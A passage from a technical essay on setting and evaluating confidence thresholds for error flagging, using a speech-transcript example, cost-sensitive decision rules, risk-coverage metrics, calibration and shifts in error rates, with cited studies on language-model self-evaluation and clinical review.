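The cutoff depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a miss costs as much as 10 false flags, the cutoff is 1/11, or about 9%, and if it costs as much as 3, the cutoff is 25%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the rule for any choice between two classes. Researchers in pattern recognition use a version called Chow's rule, after Chow's 1970 paper on when a recogniser should refuse to answer. If refusing costs the same whether or not the answer would have been right, the recogniser should refuse when the probability of an error exceeds the cost of refusing divided by the cost of an error.

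To apply the rule to the 10,000-word transcript, we need the share of errors in each band of scores.

| Confidence | Errors | Correct words | Share wrong | False flags per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 100 | 25 | 80% | 0.25 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 100 | 108 | 48% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 342 | 23% | 3.4 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 100 | 950 | 9.5% | 9.5 |
| 0.9 to 0.97 | 50 | 1,425 | 3.4% | 28.5 |
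| Above 0.97 | 50 | 6,650 | 0.7% | 133 |

With a cost ratio of 10, the first four bands are worth flagging, so the threshold is 0.9. With a ratio of 3, only the first two are worth flagging, so the threshold is 0.5. The total costs below, which count each false flag as 1, confirm both thresholds.

| Threshold | False flags | Missed errors | Total cost if a miss costs 3 | Total cost if a miss costs 10 |
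|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 0 | 500 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| 0.3 | 25 | 400 | 1,225 | 4,025 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 300 | **1,033** | 3,133 |
| 0.7 | 475 | 200 | 1,075 | 2,475 |
| 0.9 | 1,425 | 100 | 1,725 | **2,425** |
| 0.97 | 2,850 | 50 | 3,000 | 3,350 |
| Flag everything | 9,500 | 0 | 9,500 | 9,500 |

Youden's index gives a threshold of 0.9 whatever the costs are, but if a miss costs 3, that threshold is worse than having no flags.

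### What counts as a cost

The cost of a miss has to be the extra cost of missing an error compared with catching it. Suppose checking a flagged word takes 6 seconds, and an uncaught error takes up 66 seconds of someone's time later. Catching the error would also have taken 6 seconds, so the miss adds 60 seconds, and the ratio of the miss cost to the checking cost is 10, not 11. Counting the full time instead of the extra time matters more when misses take up less time. If an uncaught error takes up only 12 seconds, the ratio is 1 rather than 2, and the cutoff is 50% rather than 33%.

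Elkan warns that it is easy to write down costs that contradict each other. A well-known dataset of German loan applications comes with a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for turning away someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. But turning someone away has the same effect on the bank's cash whether or not they would have repaid. Suppose the bank lends to one customer who repays and one who defaults, and turns away one who would have repaid and one who would have defaulted. It ends up 8 units worse off than if it had lent to four customers who all repaid, yet the listed costs differ by only 6.

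The contradiction does not affect the choice of threshold. If a good loan earns 1 and a bad one loses 5, the bank should refuse anyone whose probability of default is above 1/6, and the listed costs give the same cutoff. They are misleading only when someone compares total costs between groups with different shares of bad customers. scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* demonstrates threshold tuning on these data, and its use of the listed costs to choose a cutoff is therefore sound.

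Costs can also vary from one output to the next. Elkan points out that a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraud costs it the whole amount. In the doctor's sentence from the beginning, suppose that missing a mistake in a drug name or a number is as bad as 10 false flags, that missing any other mistake is as bad as one, and that the confidence scores are accurate probabilities. The rule then flags drug names and numbers with more than a 9% chance of being wrong, and other words with more than a 50% chance. It flags "Celebrex" (12%) and "fifty" (45%), which are the only two errors, but not "takes" (38%). No single threshold could do this, because any threshold that flags "Celebrex" also flags "takes", which has a lower confidence score.

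### The average flag and the last flag

At a threshold of 0.9, the transcript's NPV is 0.22, averaged over all 1,825 flagged words. The cost rule depends only on the last words to be flagged, and just 9.5% of those with confidence between 0.7 and 0.9 are wrong.

In *The edge of discovery*, Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022) draw this distinction for scientists who test many hypotheses and follow up the most promising results. In some of their simulations, a standard procedure kept the average share of false leads at 5%, but the last result on the list was false more than 30% of the time. They recommend judging each result on its own, since the scientists can drop the last one.

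The break-even rate is also a bad target for NPV, because NPV is an average over all flags. If a miss costs 3 and a false flag costs 1, a flag is worth raising when it has at least a 25% chance of being right. Suppose the editors therefore ask for an NPV of at least 0.25 and take the highest threshold that meets it. If errors are spread evenly within each band, this threshold lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and catches 365 errors with 1,096 false flags. The false flags cost 1,096 and the 135 missed errors cost 405. The total is about 1,500, the same as with no flags at all, because the losses from the bad flags near the threshold cancel the savings from the good ones.

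On an ROC curve, the slope of the line from the origin to an operating point, multiplied by *e*/(1 − *e*), gives the odds that an average flag is right. The slope of the curve at that point, multiplied by the same factor, gives the odds for the last flag added. The factor is 1/19 here, so if a miss costs three times as much as a false alarm, the curve has to be steeper than 19/3, or 6.3, for a higher threshold to reduce the total cost. Its slope is 17.6 between the thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 but only 5.6 between 0.5 and 0.7, so the threshold should stay at 0.5. The NPV–TNR curve shows directly how often flags are right on average, but readers have to work out the odds for the last flag from the counts.

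Van Calster and colleagues discuss a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and explain that a 10% threshold means accepting up to 9 unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. That ratio applies to patients right at the threshold, and is easy to confuse with the ratio among all patients above it. Of the 894 women in their data, 578 were above the threshold and 414 of those had a malignant tumour, so operating on all 578 would have meant about 0.4 unnecessary operations for each necessary one.

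### Expected cost, F1 and net benefit

Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, argues that researchers should also use costs to evaluate a detector once its threshold is fixed. The expected cost is the total cost per output:

$$\text{EC} = c_{\text{miss}}\cdot e\cdot(1-\text{TNR}) + c_{\text{false}}\cdot(1-e)\cdot\text{false-flag rate}$$

Ferrer divides this by the cost of flagging nothing or the cost of flagging everything, whichever is lower. A result above 1 means the flags do more harm than good. If a miss costs 3, the transcript's normalised cost is 0.69 at a threshold of 0.5 and 1.15 at 0.9. Speech researchers use expected cost to evaluate programs that verify a speaker's identity, but Ferrer knows of no other field where it is standard.

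The argument against F1 starts by rewriting it:

$$1 - F_1 = \frac{\text{missed errors} + \text{false flags}}{\text{all errors} + \text{all flags}}$$

The numerator of 1 − F1 is the total cost when both kinds of mistake cost 1. The denominator grows with every flag, right or wrong, so among detectors with the same total cost, those that flag more have a higher F1. Ferrer compares three detectors on 1,000 items, of which 100 belong to the class being sought. The first makes 90 false flags and misses nothing, the second makes 45 mistakes of each kind, and the third misses 90 items and makes no false flags. All three make 90 mistakes, but their F1 scores are 0.69, 0.55 and 0.18. Many editors would agree with that order, because the first detector finds everything. Ferrer's answer is that they should then assign a higher cost to misses. Expected cost gives the same order if a miss costs 2 and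 a false flag costs 1.

A worse problem with F1 is that the cost ratio it implies depends on how good the detector is, although an editor's actual costs do not. Flagging one more word raises F1 only if the word's probability of being wrong is more than half the current F1. In the transcript, the best F1 is 0.48, so the cutoff is 24% and the implied ratio is about 3.2. If a better detector raised the best F1 to 0.8, the cutoff would be 40% and the ratio 1.5.

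*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) likewise recommends expected cost for all classification tasks and advises against F-scores and the Matthews correlation coefficient. Accuracy is a special case of expected cost in which a miss costs the same as a false flag. In the transcript, equal costs lead to a threshold of 0.3, which catches only a fifth of the errors. For *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At the two conferences not devoted to health, more than half of the papers on two-class problems reported accuracy.

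Medical researchers mostly use a related measure called net benefit. For transcripts it would be

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{errors caught}}{\text{all outputs}} - \frac{c_{\text{false}}}{c_{\text{miss}}}\cdot\frac{\text{false flags}}{\text{all outputs}}$$

A threshold of 0.9 catches 400 errors and raises 1,425 false flags. If a miss costs 10 times as much as a false flag, the net benefit is the same as catching 257.5 errors with no false flags, because the false flags offset 142.5 of the 400. Net benefit is a rescaled expected cost, so both favour the same threshold on the same data. Ferrer prefers the normalised cost because a value of 1 always marks a useless detector. Flagging nothing always has a net benefit of 0, but when flagging everything does better, readers need that score for comparison too. This is why decision curves, which plot net benefit against the cutoff, usually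 include a line for each policy, as *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains.

### How well calibrated the scores must be

The cutoff applies to the real probability of error, so applying it directly to a confidence score assumes that the score is calibrated. The ovarian tumour model was miscalibrated for the women in Van Calster and colleagues' data, who had 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. If missing a malignant tumour is 9 times as bad as operating unnecessarily, the formula gives a threshold of 10%, but the threshold with the lowest cost was 6%. In Ferrer's simulation with miscalibrated scores, the formula's threshold gave a normalised cost of 0.604, compared with 0.366 for the best threshold. With calibrated scores, the two thresholds were almost the same.

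A speech recogniser that is overconfident in Laptev and Ginsburg's sense has the same problem. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the formula puts the threshold at 0.9, and most of the errors go unflagged.

People can set thresholds by cost without calibrated scores. The totals for the transcript came from counts alone, and anyone with labelled data can search for the threshold with the lowest total cost in the same way. Elkan recommends this for classifiers that rank cases well but give probabilities that are too extreme. Ferrer accepts it as long as users search again whenever the costs change. Calibrated scores let them skip the new search, or use different cutoffs for drug names and ordinary words.

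Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that the scores only need to put each case on the correct side of the cutoff. Their formal requirement is that cases above the cutoff have the condition more often than the cutoff rate, and cases below it less often. This is too weak because it concerns averages, and the requirement has to hold at every score. With a cutoff of 9.1%, a threshold of 0.97 on the transcript passes, since 13.6% of the flagged words and 0.7% of the others are wrong. But it costs 3,350, while a threshold of 0.9 would cost 2,425.

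Expected calibration error is little help in judging any of this. Researchers calculate it by sorting the outputs into bins by score and averaging the bins' gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by bin size. A recogniser that gave every word in the transcript a confidence of 0.95 would have a calibration error of 0, because 95% of the words are right, but no threshold could separate any errors from the correct words. Wang and colleagues also found that a low calibration error does not ensure a good NPV–TNR curve. Even when the scores are informative, the average can hide poor calibration in the words that matter. If a recogniser gave exact probabilities for 95% of its words but understated the chance of error by 30 percentage points for the 5% with the lowest confidence, its expected calibration error would be only 1.5%.

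The result also depends on the bins. Ferrer notes that a single bin gives an error of 0 whenever average confidence equals accuracy, while many bins on a small dataset exaggerate the error. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) concludes that expected calibration error is informative for decisions but often impossible to estimate from data. It proposes a measure that checks calibration over whole intervals of scores. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) also seeks a measure that can be estimated from a small sample and that limits the harm to anyone who acts on the probabilities. For a single cost ratio, Ferrer has a simpler test, which measures the harm from poor calibration as the difference between the cost at the formula's threshold and the cost at the best threshold found on separate data.

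Recalibrating the scores can make things worse when there are few errors to learn from. Suppose developers replace each score with the observed error share in its bin, using a sample of 1,000 words with about 50 errors. Only about 12 of these words would have scores below 0.3, so a narrow bin might contain just two. Each has an 80% chance of being wrong, so there is a 4% chance that both are right. If they were, the developers would assign that bin an error probability of 0, and the rule would never flag words in it, however costly a miss was. Ferrer warns against this kind of overfitting and usually gets good results from simply rescaling and shifting the log probabilities, with the corrections fitted on separate data. This method is much less likely to produce an extreme estimate from a few unusual words, but it cannot correct a problem that affects only one part of the scale.

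*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. In a transcript, drug names could have their own threshold if the recogniser is especially overconfident about them.

### When nobody knows the costs

Costs are usually harder to get than calibrated scores. Clinicians from several countries discussed Van Calster and colleagues' model, and their thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold implies that missing a malignant tumour is as bad as 19 unnecessary operations, while a 40% threshold implies that it is as bad as 1.5. For a medical transcript, someone would have to weigh a few seconds of an editor's time against a small chance of injuring a patient.

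A rough estimate of the cost ratio is often good enough, though. Among the transcript's five thresholds, 0.9 has the lowest total cost for any ratio between 9.5 and 28.5. A slightly wrong threshold also adds little to the total, because either choice has nearly the same expected cost for the words affected. If a miss costs 10, choosing 0.7 instead of 0.9 raises the total cost by only 2%.

Researchers who know only a range of plausible cutoffs can average the cost over that range. Flores, Schiff and colleagues compared models of breast cancer risk for deciding who should take a preventive drug, for which suggested cutoffs run from 1.66% to 3%. One model had the worst overall Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities), at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others, but it did best when they averaged the cost over the suggested cutoffs alone. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the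 Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, on screening for opioid misuse, instead adds up net benefit over a range of cutoffs. Flores, Schiff and colleagues think such totals are hard to interpret, because net benefit gives a correctly treated patient the same value at every cutoff, even though patients who would choose different cutoffs weigh the side effects differently.

Some editors don't need a cost ratio. If an editor has time to check 333 words, the best choice is the 333 words with the lowest confidence, as long as each is worth checking.

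Supporters of the NPV–TNR curve can reasonably reply to the demand for costs that a minimum NPV is often the form in which people can state them. An editor may have no idea how many wasted checks a missed error is worth, but after an hour's work will know whether one real error in every two flags is tolerable. The share of flags that are correct may also matter in its own right, because an editor may stop trusting the flags when most of them are wrong. The cost rule doesn't account for this, since it assigns the same cost to every false flag.

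Reading the minimum as a break-even rate is a mistake. The table shows which cost ratios each minimum implies for the transcript.

| Minimum NPV | Threshold it selects | Cost ratio if the minimum were the break-even rate | Cost ratios for which this threshold is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.25 to 1.1 |
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 to 3.4 |
| 0.35 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 3.4 to 9.5 |
| 0.20 | 0.9 | 4 | 9.5 to 28.5 |
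| 0.10 | 0.97 | 9 | 28.5 to 133 |

An editor who asks for half of the flags to be right is treating a miss as 1.1 to 3.4 times as bad as a false flag, which seems low for a medical record. Asking for only a fifth to be right fits an editor who would do 10 or 20 wasted checks to avoid one missed error.

The implied ratio also changes with the error share. If 20% of the words were wrong and each threshold kept its TNR and false-flag rate, a minimum NPV of 0.5 would lead to a threshold of 0.9 and imply a ratio between 2 and 6. If 1% were wrong, none of the five thresholds would meet the minimum, and the editor would get no flags. But if a miss costs three times as much as a false flag, a threshold of 0.3 would be worth using, since it would catch 20 of the 100 errors with 26 false flags.

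Ferrer makes the same objection to fixed targets for the share of cases caught, and Van Calster and colleagues say that such targets have no basis in decision theory. Ferrer proposes finding the cost ratio that a target implies on one dataset, checking that it is reasonable, and then keeping the ratio fixed instead of the target. A hospital that wants to catch 80% of the errors in the transcript would learn that it is treating a missed error as 9.5 to 28.5 times as bad as a false flag. If its doctors think that missing a wrong drug name is a hundred times as bad, the target is too low.

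## The case for judging the outputs that are let through

If a wrong drug name isn't flagged, it goes into the patient's record, where the next doctor has no reason to doubt it. Someone who worries mainly about this will want to know how many of the unflagged words are wrong. Selective prediction researchers have built their measures around that question. They usually assume a system that withholds its least confident outputs, or passes them to a person, and uses the rest unchecked.

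Researchers in selective classification describe each threshold with two numbers. Coverage, *c*, is the share of outputs left unflagged. Selective risk, *r*, or more plainly the residual error rate, is the share of unflagged outputs that are wrong, which equals 1 − PPV. Plotting *r* against *c* as the threshold moves gives the risk-coverage curve. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied this approach to deep networks because they thought users could more easily state a maximum error rate than put a number on the harm from each kind of mistake. Their example is an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where the harm from a needless or missed handover is hard to quantify.

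| Threshold | Words flagged | Coverage | Errors left | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 0 | 100% | 500 | 5.0% |
| 0.3 | 125 | 98.8% | 400 | 4.1% |
| 0.5 | 333 | 96.7% | 300 | 3.1% |
| 0.7 | 775 | 92.3% | 200 | 2.2% |
| 0.9 | 1,825 | 81.8% | 100 | 1.2% |
| 0.97 | 3,300 | 67.0% | 50 | 0.75% |

For the 10,000-word transcript, the residual error rate falls more than fivefold between the lowest threshold and the highest. PPV contains the same information but only rises from 0.96 to 0.99, which makes the improvement look small. Readers can also use the residual error rate to judge how far to trust the text. At a threshold of 0.97, the detector catches 90% of the errors, but a letter with 300 unflagged words would still contain about two mistakes.

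### From coverage and risk to NPV and TNR

The product *c* · *r* is the share of all outputs that are missed errors. At a threshold of 0.7, it is 0.9225 × 0.0217, or 0.02, which is 200 words in 10,000. If we know the error share *e*, the other two rates follow:

$$\text{TNR} = 1-\frac{c\,r}{e}, \qquad \text{NPV} = \frac{e-c\,r}{1-c}$$

The risk-coverage curve and the NPV–TNR curve contain the same information, but their supporters disagree about which quantity to constrain. In the transcript, keeping the residual error rate to at most 2% requires a threshold of 0.9, where the NPV is 0.22. An editor who wants an NPV of at least 0.5 would choose a threshold of 0.5 and leave 3.1% of the unflagged words wrong. When coverage is close to 1, limiting the residual error rate to *r* is nearly the same as requiring a TNR of at least 1 − *r*/*e*, where *e* is the overall error rate, so the required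 TNR rises as errors become more common.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, show the trade-off on real data. Their network misclassified 6.46% of the validation images. They set the threshold on half of these images and tested it on the other half. The last two columns of the table below come from the formulas above and assume the network also misclassified 6.46% of the test half.

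| Error limit | Coverage | Residual error rate | TNR | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.61% | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 4% | 93.2% | 3.80% | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% | 0.28 | 0.44 |

With a limit of 1%, the network withheld about nine in ten of its errors, but it had got nearly three quarters of the withheld images right.

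*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to set the threshold. Users can fix the highest acceptable risk and maximise coverage, as Geifman and El-Yaniv did, or fix the lowest acceptable coverage and minimise risk. With the second option, the metrics mostly agree. If two confidence scores flag the same number of words in the same transcript, the one that catches more errors has the higher TNR, the higher NPV and the lower residual error rate.

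### AURC and AUGRC

To compare confidence scores without choosing a threshold, most researchers in this field use the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. It is the average residual error rate over all levels of coverage, so lower is better:

$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 r(c)\,dc$$

If errors are spread evenly within each band of scores, the transcript has an AURC of about 0.011. Random flagging would give 0.05 and a perfect ranking about 0.001. Almost half of the 0.011 comes from coverages below 67%, where the editor would check more than a third of the words.

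Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC gives far too much weight to high-confidence errors. An error in position *i*, counting from the most confident output, contributes 1/*i* to the risk when the system accepts *i* outputs, 1/(*i* + 1) when it accepts one more, and so on. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) writes AURC as a sum of such weights. With 10,000 outputs, an error in position 1 counts about 14 times as much as one in the middle.

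Suppose a system produces ten words, two of them wrong. In one ranking the errors have the highest and lowest confidence, and in another they rank fifth and sixth. Both rankings have an ROC area of 0.5, but AURC is 0.30 for the first and 0.15 for the second. The difference comes mainly from thresholds nobody would use, which accept only one or two words.

Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with what they call generalised risk, the number of missed errors divided by *all* outputs, which is *c* · *r*. The area under this curve is AUGRC. In the ten-word example it is 0.11 for both rankings. It also has a simple relationship to the ROC area:

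$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUC-ROC})\,e(1-e)+\tfrac{1}{2}e^2$$

The transcript's AUGRC is about 0.007, so a threshold set at a random coverage would let through about 70 errors on average. Traub and colleagues also interpret AUGRC as the chance that, of two randomly drawn outputs, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence, but their formula gives half that chance.

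In a comparison of 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets. On CIFAR-10, AURC rated one method above another that had higher accuracy and ranked its errors better. A few confident failures, out of 446, were enough to cause this, and those images were ambiguous or mislabelled. The same could easily happen with transcripts. If the alignment with the reference marks a correct word as an error, that word will often have high confidence, and AURC would give the labelling mistake more weight than most real errors.

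AUGRC corrects this, but when scores are compared on the same outputs, the error share is the same for all of them, so AUGRC ranks them exactly as the ROC area does. Removing all 133 false flags at the threshold of 0.5 would lower AUGRC by only about one missed error per 10,000 words. AUGRC is more useful when the systems also differ in accuracy, because it improves both when a system makes fewer errors and when it ranks them better. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial area for applications where some levels of coverage are irrelevant.

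Another common correction, excess AURC, subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) presents it as a measure for use across models, but it still depends on the error share. Random flagging has an excess AURC of 0.049 when 5% of outputs are wrong and 0.179 when 20% are.

### Fixing the share of errors caught

Some researchers share the worry about missed errors but fix a high TNR and report the resulting false-flag rate. Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025) did this in *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* for language models that solve problems in several steps. They wanted to know whether a confidence score should cover the whole response or each step separately.

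A version of the Llama 3.2 model was trained on two tasks. In GSM8K, it solves school mathematics problems with a calculator, in about five steps. In CoQA, it answers a series of questions about a text, about 13 per conversation. GPT-5 labelled each response right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer, and a manual check of 100 samples from each dataset found that more than 96% of the labels were accurate. When each step is scored separately, the lowest confidence among the steps can be used for the whole response, so that it is flagged if any step looks doubtful.

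The table shows the false-flag rate at the threshold that catches 90% of the errors. If a scorer could not catch 90% without flagging everything, the table shows the highest percentage it could catch.

| Scorer | GSM8K, whole response | GSM8K, by step | CoQA, whole response | CoQA, by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama model trained to score responses | 0.441 | 0.314 | 0.732 | 0.169 |
| Classifier using the model's internal states | Caught 77% | 0.647 | 0.643 | 0.169 |
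| Self-certainty (from token probabilities) | 0.812 | 0.945 | 0.950 | 0.374 |
| GPT-4.1-mini as a judge | Caught 81% | Caught 48% | 0.880 | 0.476 |
| Confidence stated by the model itself | Caught 13% | Caught 10% | Caught 77% | 0.587 |

Scoring each step helped every method on CoQA, but the results on GSM8K were mixed. The trained scorer did best overall. In 60 of the 879 mathematics problems, the answer was correct but the reasoning was faulty. The trained scorer caught 60% of these cases when it scored each step and 37% when it scored the whole response.

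Measuring performance at a fixed operating point gives information that the ROC area does not. For whole responses on GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini has a higher ROC area than the trained scorer (0.880 against 0.843), but no usable threshold on its scores catches 90% of the errors, presumably because it gives many wrong responses the same top score as right ones. On CoQA, the two best step-by-step scorers have ROC areas of 0.952 and 0.919 but the same false-flag rate of 0.169.

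Readers can still infer little about the flags from a false-flag rate unless they also know the error share. Mavi and colleagues do not make clear whether the step-by-step results on CoQA count single answers, of which 18.8% were wrong, or whole conversations, of which 83.9% contained a mistake. With a false-flag rate of 0.169, about 55% of the flags would be right in the first case and 97% in the second, and errors are common in both. In another test, on questions about real clinical notes, the trained scorer had a false-flag rate of 0.152, but Mavi and colleagues do not report the error share. About 24% of the flags would be right if 5% of the answers were wrong, and about 6% if 1% were wrong.

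The names of these measures can also be misleading. Mavi and colleagues treat errors as positives, so their "FPR@0.9 recall" is the false-flag rate at a TNR of 0.9. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) lists the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. If correct outputs are the positives, this measure is the share of errors missed when the false-flag rate is 5%. In the transcript, the first measure would be 0.30 and the second 0.40, at different thresholds.

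### Outputs that nobody checks

The residual error rate is most useful when people rely on the unflagged outputs and handle the rest differently. Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech*, wanted to find recordings of Dutch and English children that need no manual transcription. For reading exercises, they accepted a transcript if two versions of Whisper produced exactly the text the child was supposed to read. For conversations, the two versions had to agree and a language model had to find nothing odd in the result.

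These rules accepted between 21.0% and 55.9% of the utterances, and at most 2.6% of the accepted ones contained a mistake. For the English conversations, the method rejected 72% of the correct transcripts. That false-flag rate would be terrible for an editor, but it does little harm to someone building a dataset, because every accepted utterance saves work and the rejected ones would have needed a human transcriber anyway.

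Lathouwers and colleagues define their utterance error rate as a share of the full dataset, which would be generalised risk, but they report it as a share of accepted utterances. For English conversations, the rate is 2.0% of accepted utterances, or 0.4% of the full dataset. The right denominator depends on what happens to the flagged outputs. If users discard them, selective risk gives the error share of the outputs that remain. If editors correct every flagged error and keep the text, generalised risk gives the error share of the finished document.

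Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, include imperfect review in the calculation. They tested 16 language-model systems on 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence, and a threshold decided whether to accept the answer or send it to a clinician. If *h* is the share of reviewed cases that end up right, the share of all cases that end up right is

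$$R = c\,(1-r) + (1-c)\,h$$

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that *h* is 0.9. They chose each threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half, aiming to get at least 76% right. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but GPT-5.4 needed review for 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 for only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones, with an ROC area of 0.681 against 0.601 for GPT-5.4.

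Both combinations passed the test, with estimated totals of 85.6% right for Sonnet 5 and 82.8% for GPT-5.4. Solving the formula for *r* shows that about 16% of the answers accepted from Sonnet 5 and about 22% of those accepted from GPT-5.4 were wrong. A hospital that files accepted audits without reviewing them should probably set a limit on the error rate among accepted answers as well as on the total.

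When systems state their confidence in round numbers, users have few thresholds to choose from. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values in these tests, and the only threshold that met the target on the first half of the cases sent everything to review.

Other work on language models reports similar operating points, though the remaining error rates are often high. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) suggests that a Llama model could handle 84% of tasks about Nigeria automatically with nearly 90% reliability, which would leave about one in ten accepted answers wrong. For Cameroon, people would have to handle about 47% of cases to get accuracy above 80%.

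How large an improvement looks can depend on whether coverage or risk is held fixed. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen-7B checked its own answers to science questions. Compared with a score based on average token probabilities, self-checking reduced the error rate at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1%. At a fixed error rate of 10%, it raised coverage from 0.9% to 46.3%, which matters much more to anyone who needs that error rate.

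### Reviewers with limited time

The residual error rate is a poor guide for an editor who can check only a few hundred words. Flagging the transcript's 125 least confident words catches 100 errors, the most errors per word checked at any of the five thresholds, but lowers the residual error rate only from 5.0% to 4.1%. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.97 cuts the rate by more than a third, from 1.2% to 0.75%, but the editor has to check another 1,475 words to find 50 more errors.

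A limit on the residual error rate can also be too easy to meet. The transcript would meet a 5% limit with no flags, even though four in five flags at the lowest threshold would be right. Adding the 9,500 words of easy headings that raised the ROC area earlier would halve the residual error rate at a threshold of 0.7, from 2.2% to 1.1%, but leave the same 200 errors in the text.

The coverage levels researchers usually report suit systems that make many errors. *ShiftGuard* (2026), on image classification, gives selective risk at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%. If 1% of outputs are wrong, 90% coverage flags 10% of outputs, so at least nine in ten flags are false, however good the confidence score is. An area under the curve does not solve this, as *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) warns that a method can have a better area because it does well at coverages of 50% to 70%, yet still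 miss more critical cases at 80%.

The choice of measure can matter a great deal when errors are very rare. In *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), human annotators found 20 false claims about the submitted papers in 1,161 real peer reviews from a machine learning conference. A version of the Qwen3 model trained on artificial examples caught all 20, with a false-flag rate of 22.1%. Judged only by what gets through, this result is perfect, because the residual error rate falls from 1.7% to zero. But the model flagged about 272 reviews, and only 7% of those flags were right. Each flagged review has to be checked against a long technical paper, so conference organisers with time for 30 checks would find only about two of the false claims if they picked flagged reviews at random.

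## Whether a chosen threshold holds on new data

People choose a threshold using labelled outputs and then apply it to outputs nobody has checked, whether they set it by a minimum NPV, a cost ratio or a limit on the residual error rate. The new outputs may contain more or fewer errors, or errors with higher confidence scores. The threshold may also have looked good by luck, because the labelled sample contained so few errors.

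### When errors become more or less common

At a threshold of 0.7, the 10,000-word transcript has a TNR of 0.60 and a false-flag rate of 0.05. Even if both rates stay the same, NPV depends heavily on the share of words that are wrong.

| Error share | Errors flagged | Correct words flagged | NPV | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,200 | 400 | 0.75 | 9.5% |
| 5% | 300 | 475 | 0.39 | 2.2% |
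| 1% | 60 | 495 | 0.11 | 0.4% |

An upgrade that reduces the recogniser's errors can also make its flags less reliable. If the error share drops from 5% to 1%, the proportion of flags that are correct falls from about two in five to one in nine.

The conversion is easiest in odds. If the error share changes from *e* to *e*′, then

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds}\times\frac{e'/(1-e')}{e/(1-e)}$$

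where the odds are NPV/(1 − NPV). In the transcript the old odds are 300 to 475, or 0.63. Going from 5% to 1% multiplies them by 19/99, which gives 0.12 and an NPV of 0.11.

Under the same assumption, users can estimate the new error share without labelling anything:

$$e' = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{false-flag rate}}{\text{TNR} - \text{false-flag rate}}$$

If the threshold starts flagging 16% of the words instead of 7.75%, the error share has risen to (0.16 − 0.05)/(0.60 − 0.05), or 20%.

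*HalluScan* (2026) shows that a threshold can perform badly when the share of errors changes greatly. It tests six methods of detecting false statements by language models, choosing thresholds that maximise F1 in one subject area and applying them to another. In the science questions 93% of the answers were wrong, and in the common-sense questions 2.5%. Thresholds from the areas with many errors had an F1 of only 0.06 on the common-sense questions, where flagging every answer would have scored 0.05. This is to be expected, because when 93% of answers are wrong, flagging everything has an F1 of 0.96, so maximising F1 leads to a threshold that flags nearly everything. However, the common-sense result is based on only five errors in 200 answers.

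The conversion formula fails if the distribution of scores changes for either errors or correct words. One sign of this is a change in the ROC area. Aggarwal and colleagues trained their confidence module on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, where its ROC area was 0.884. On each of the eight other test sets the area was lower, between 0.705 and 0.849. The underlying recogniser's word error rate also ranged from 2.6% to 25.5% across the nine sets, so anyone moving a threshold between them would face changes in both the score distributions and the error rate.

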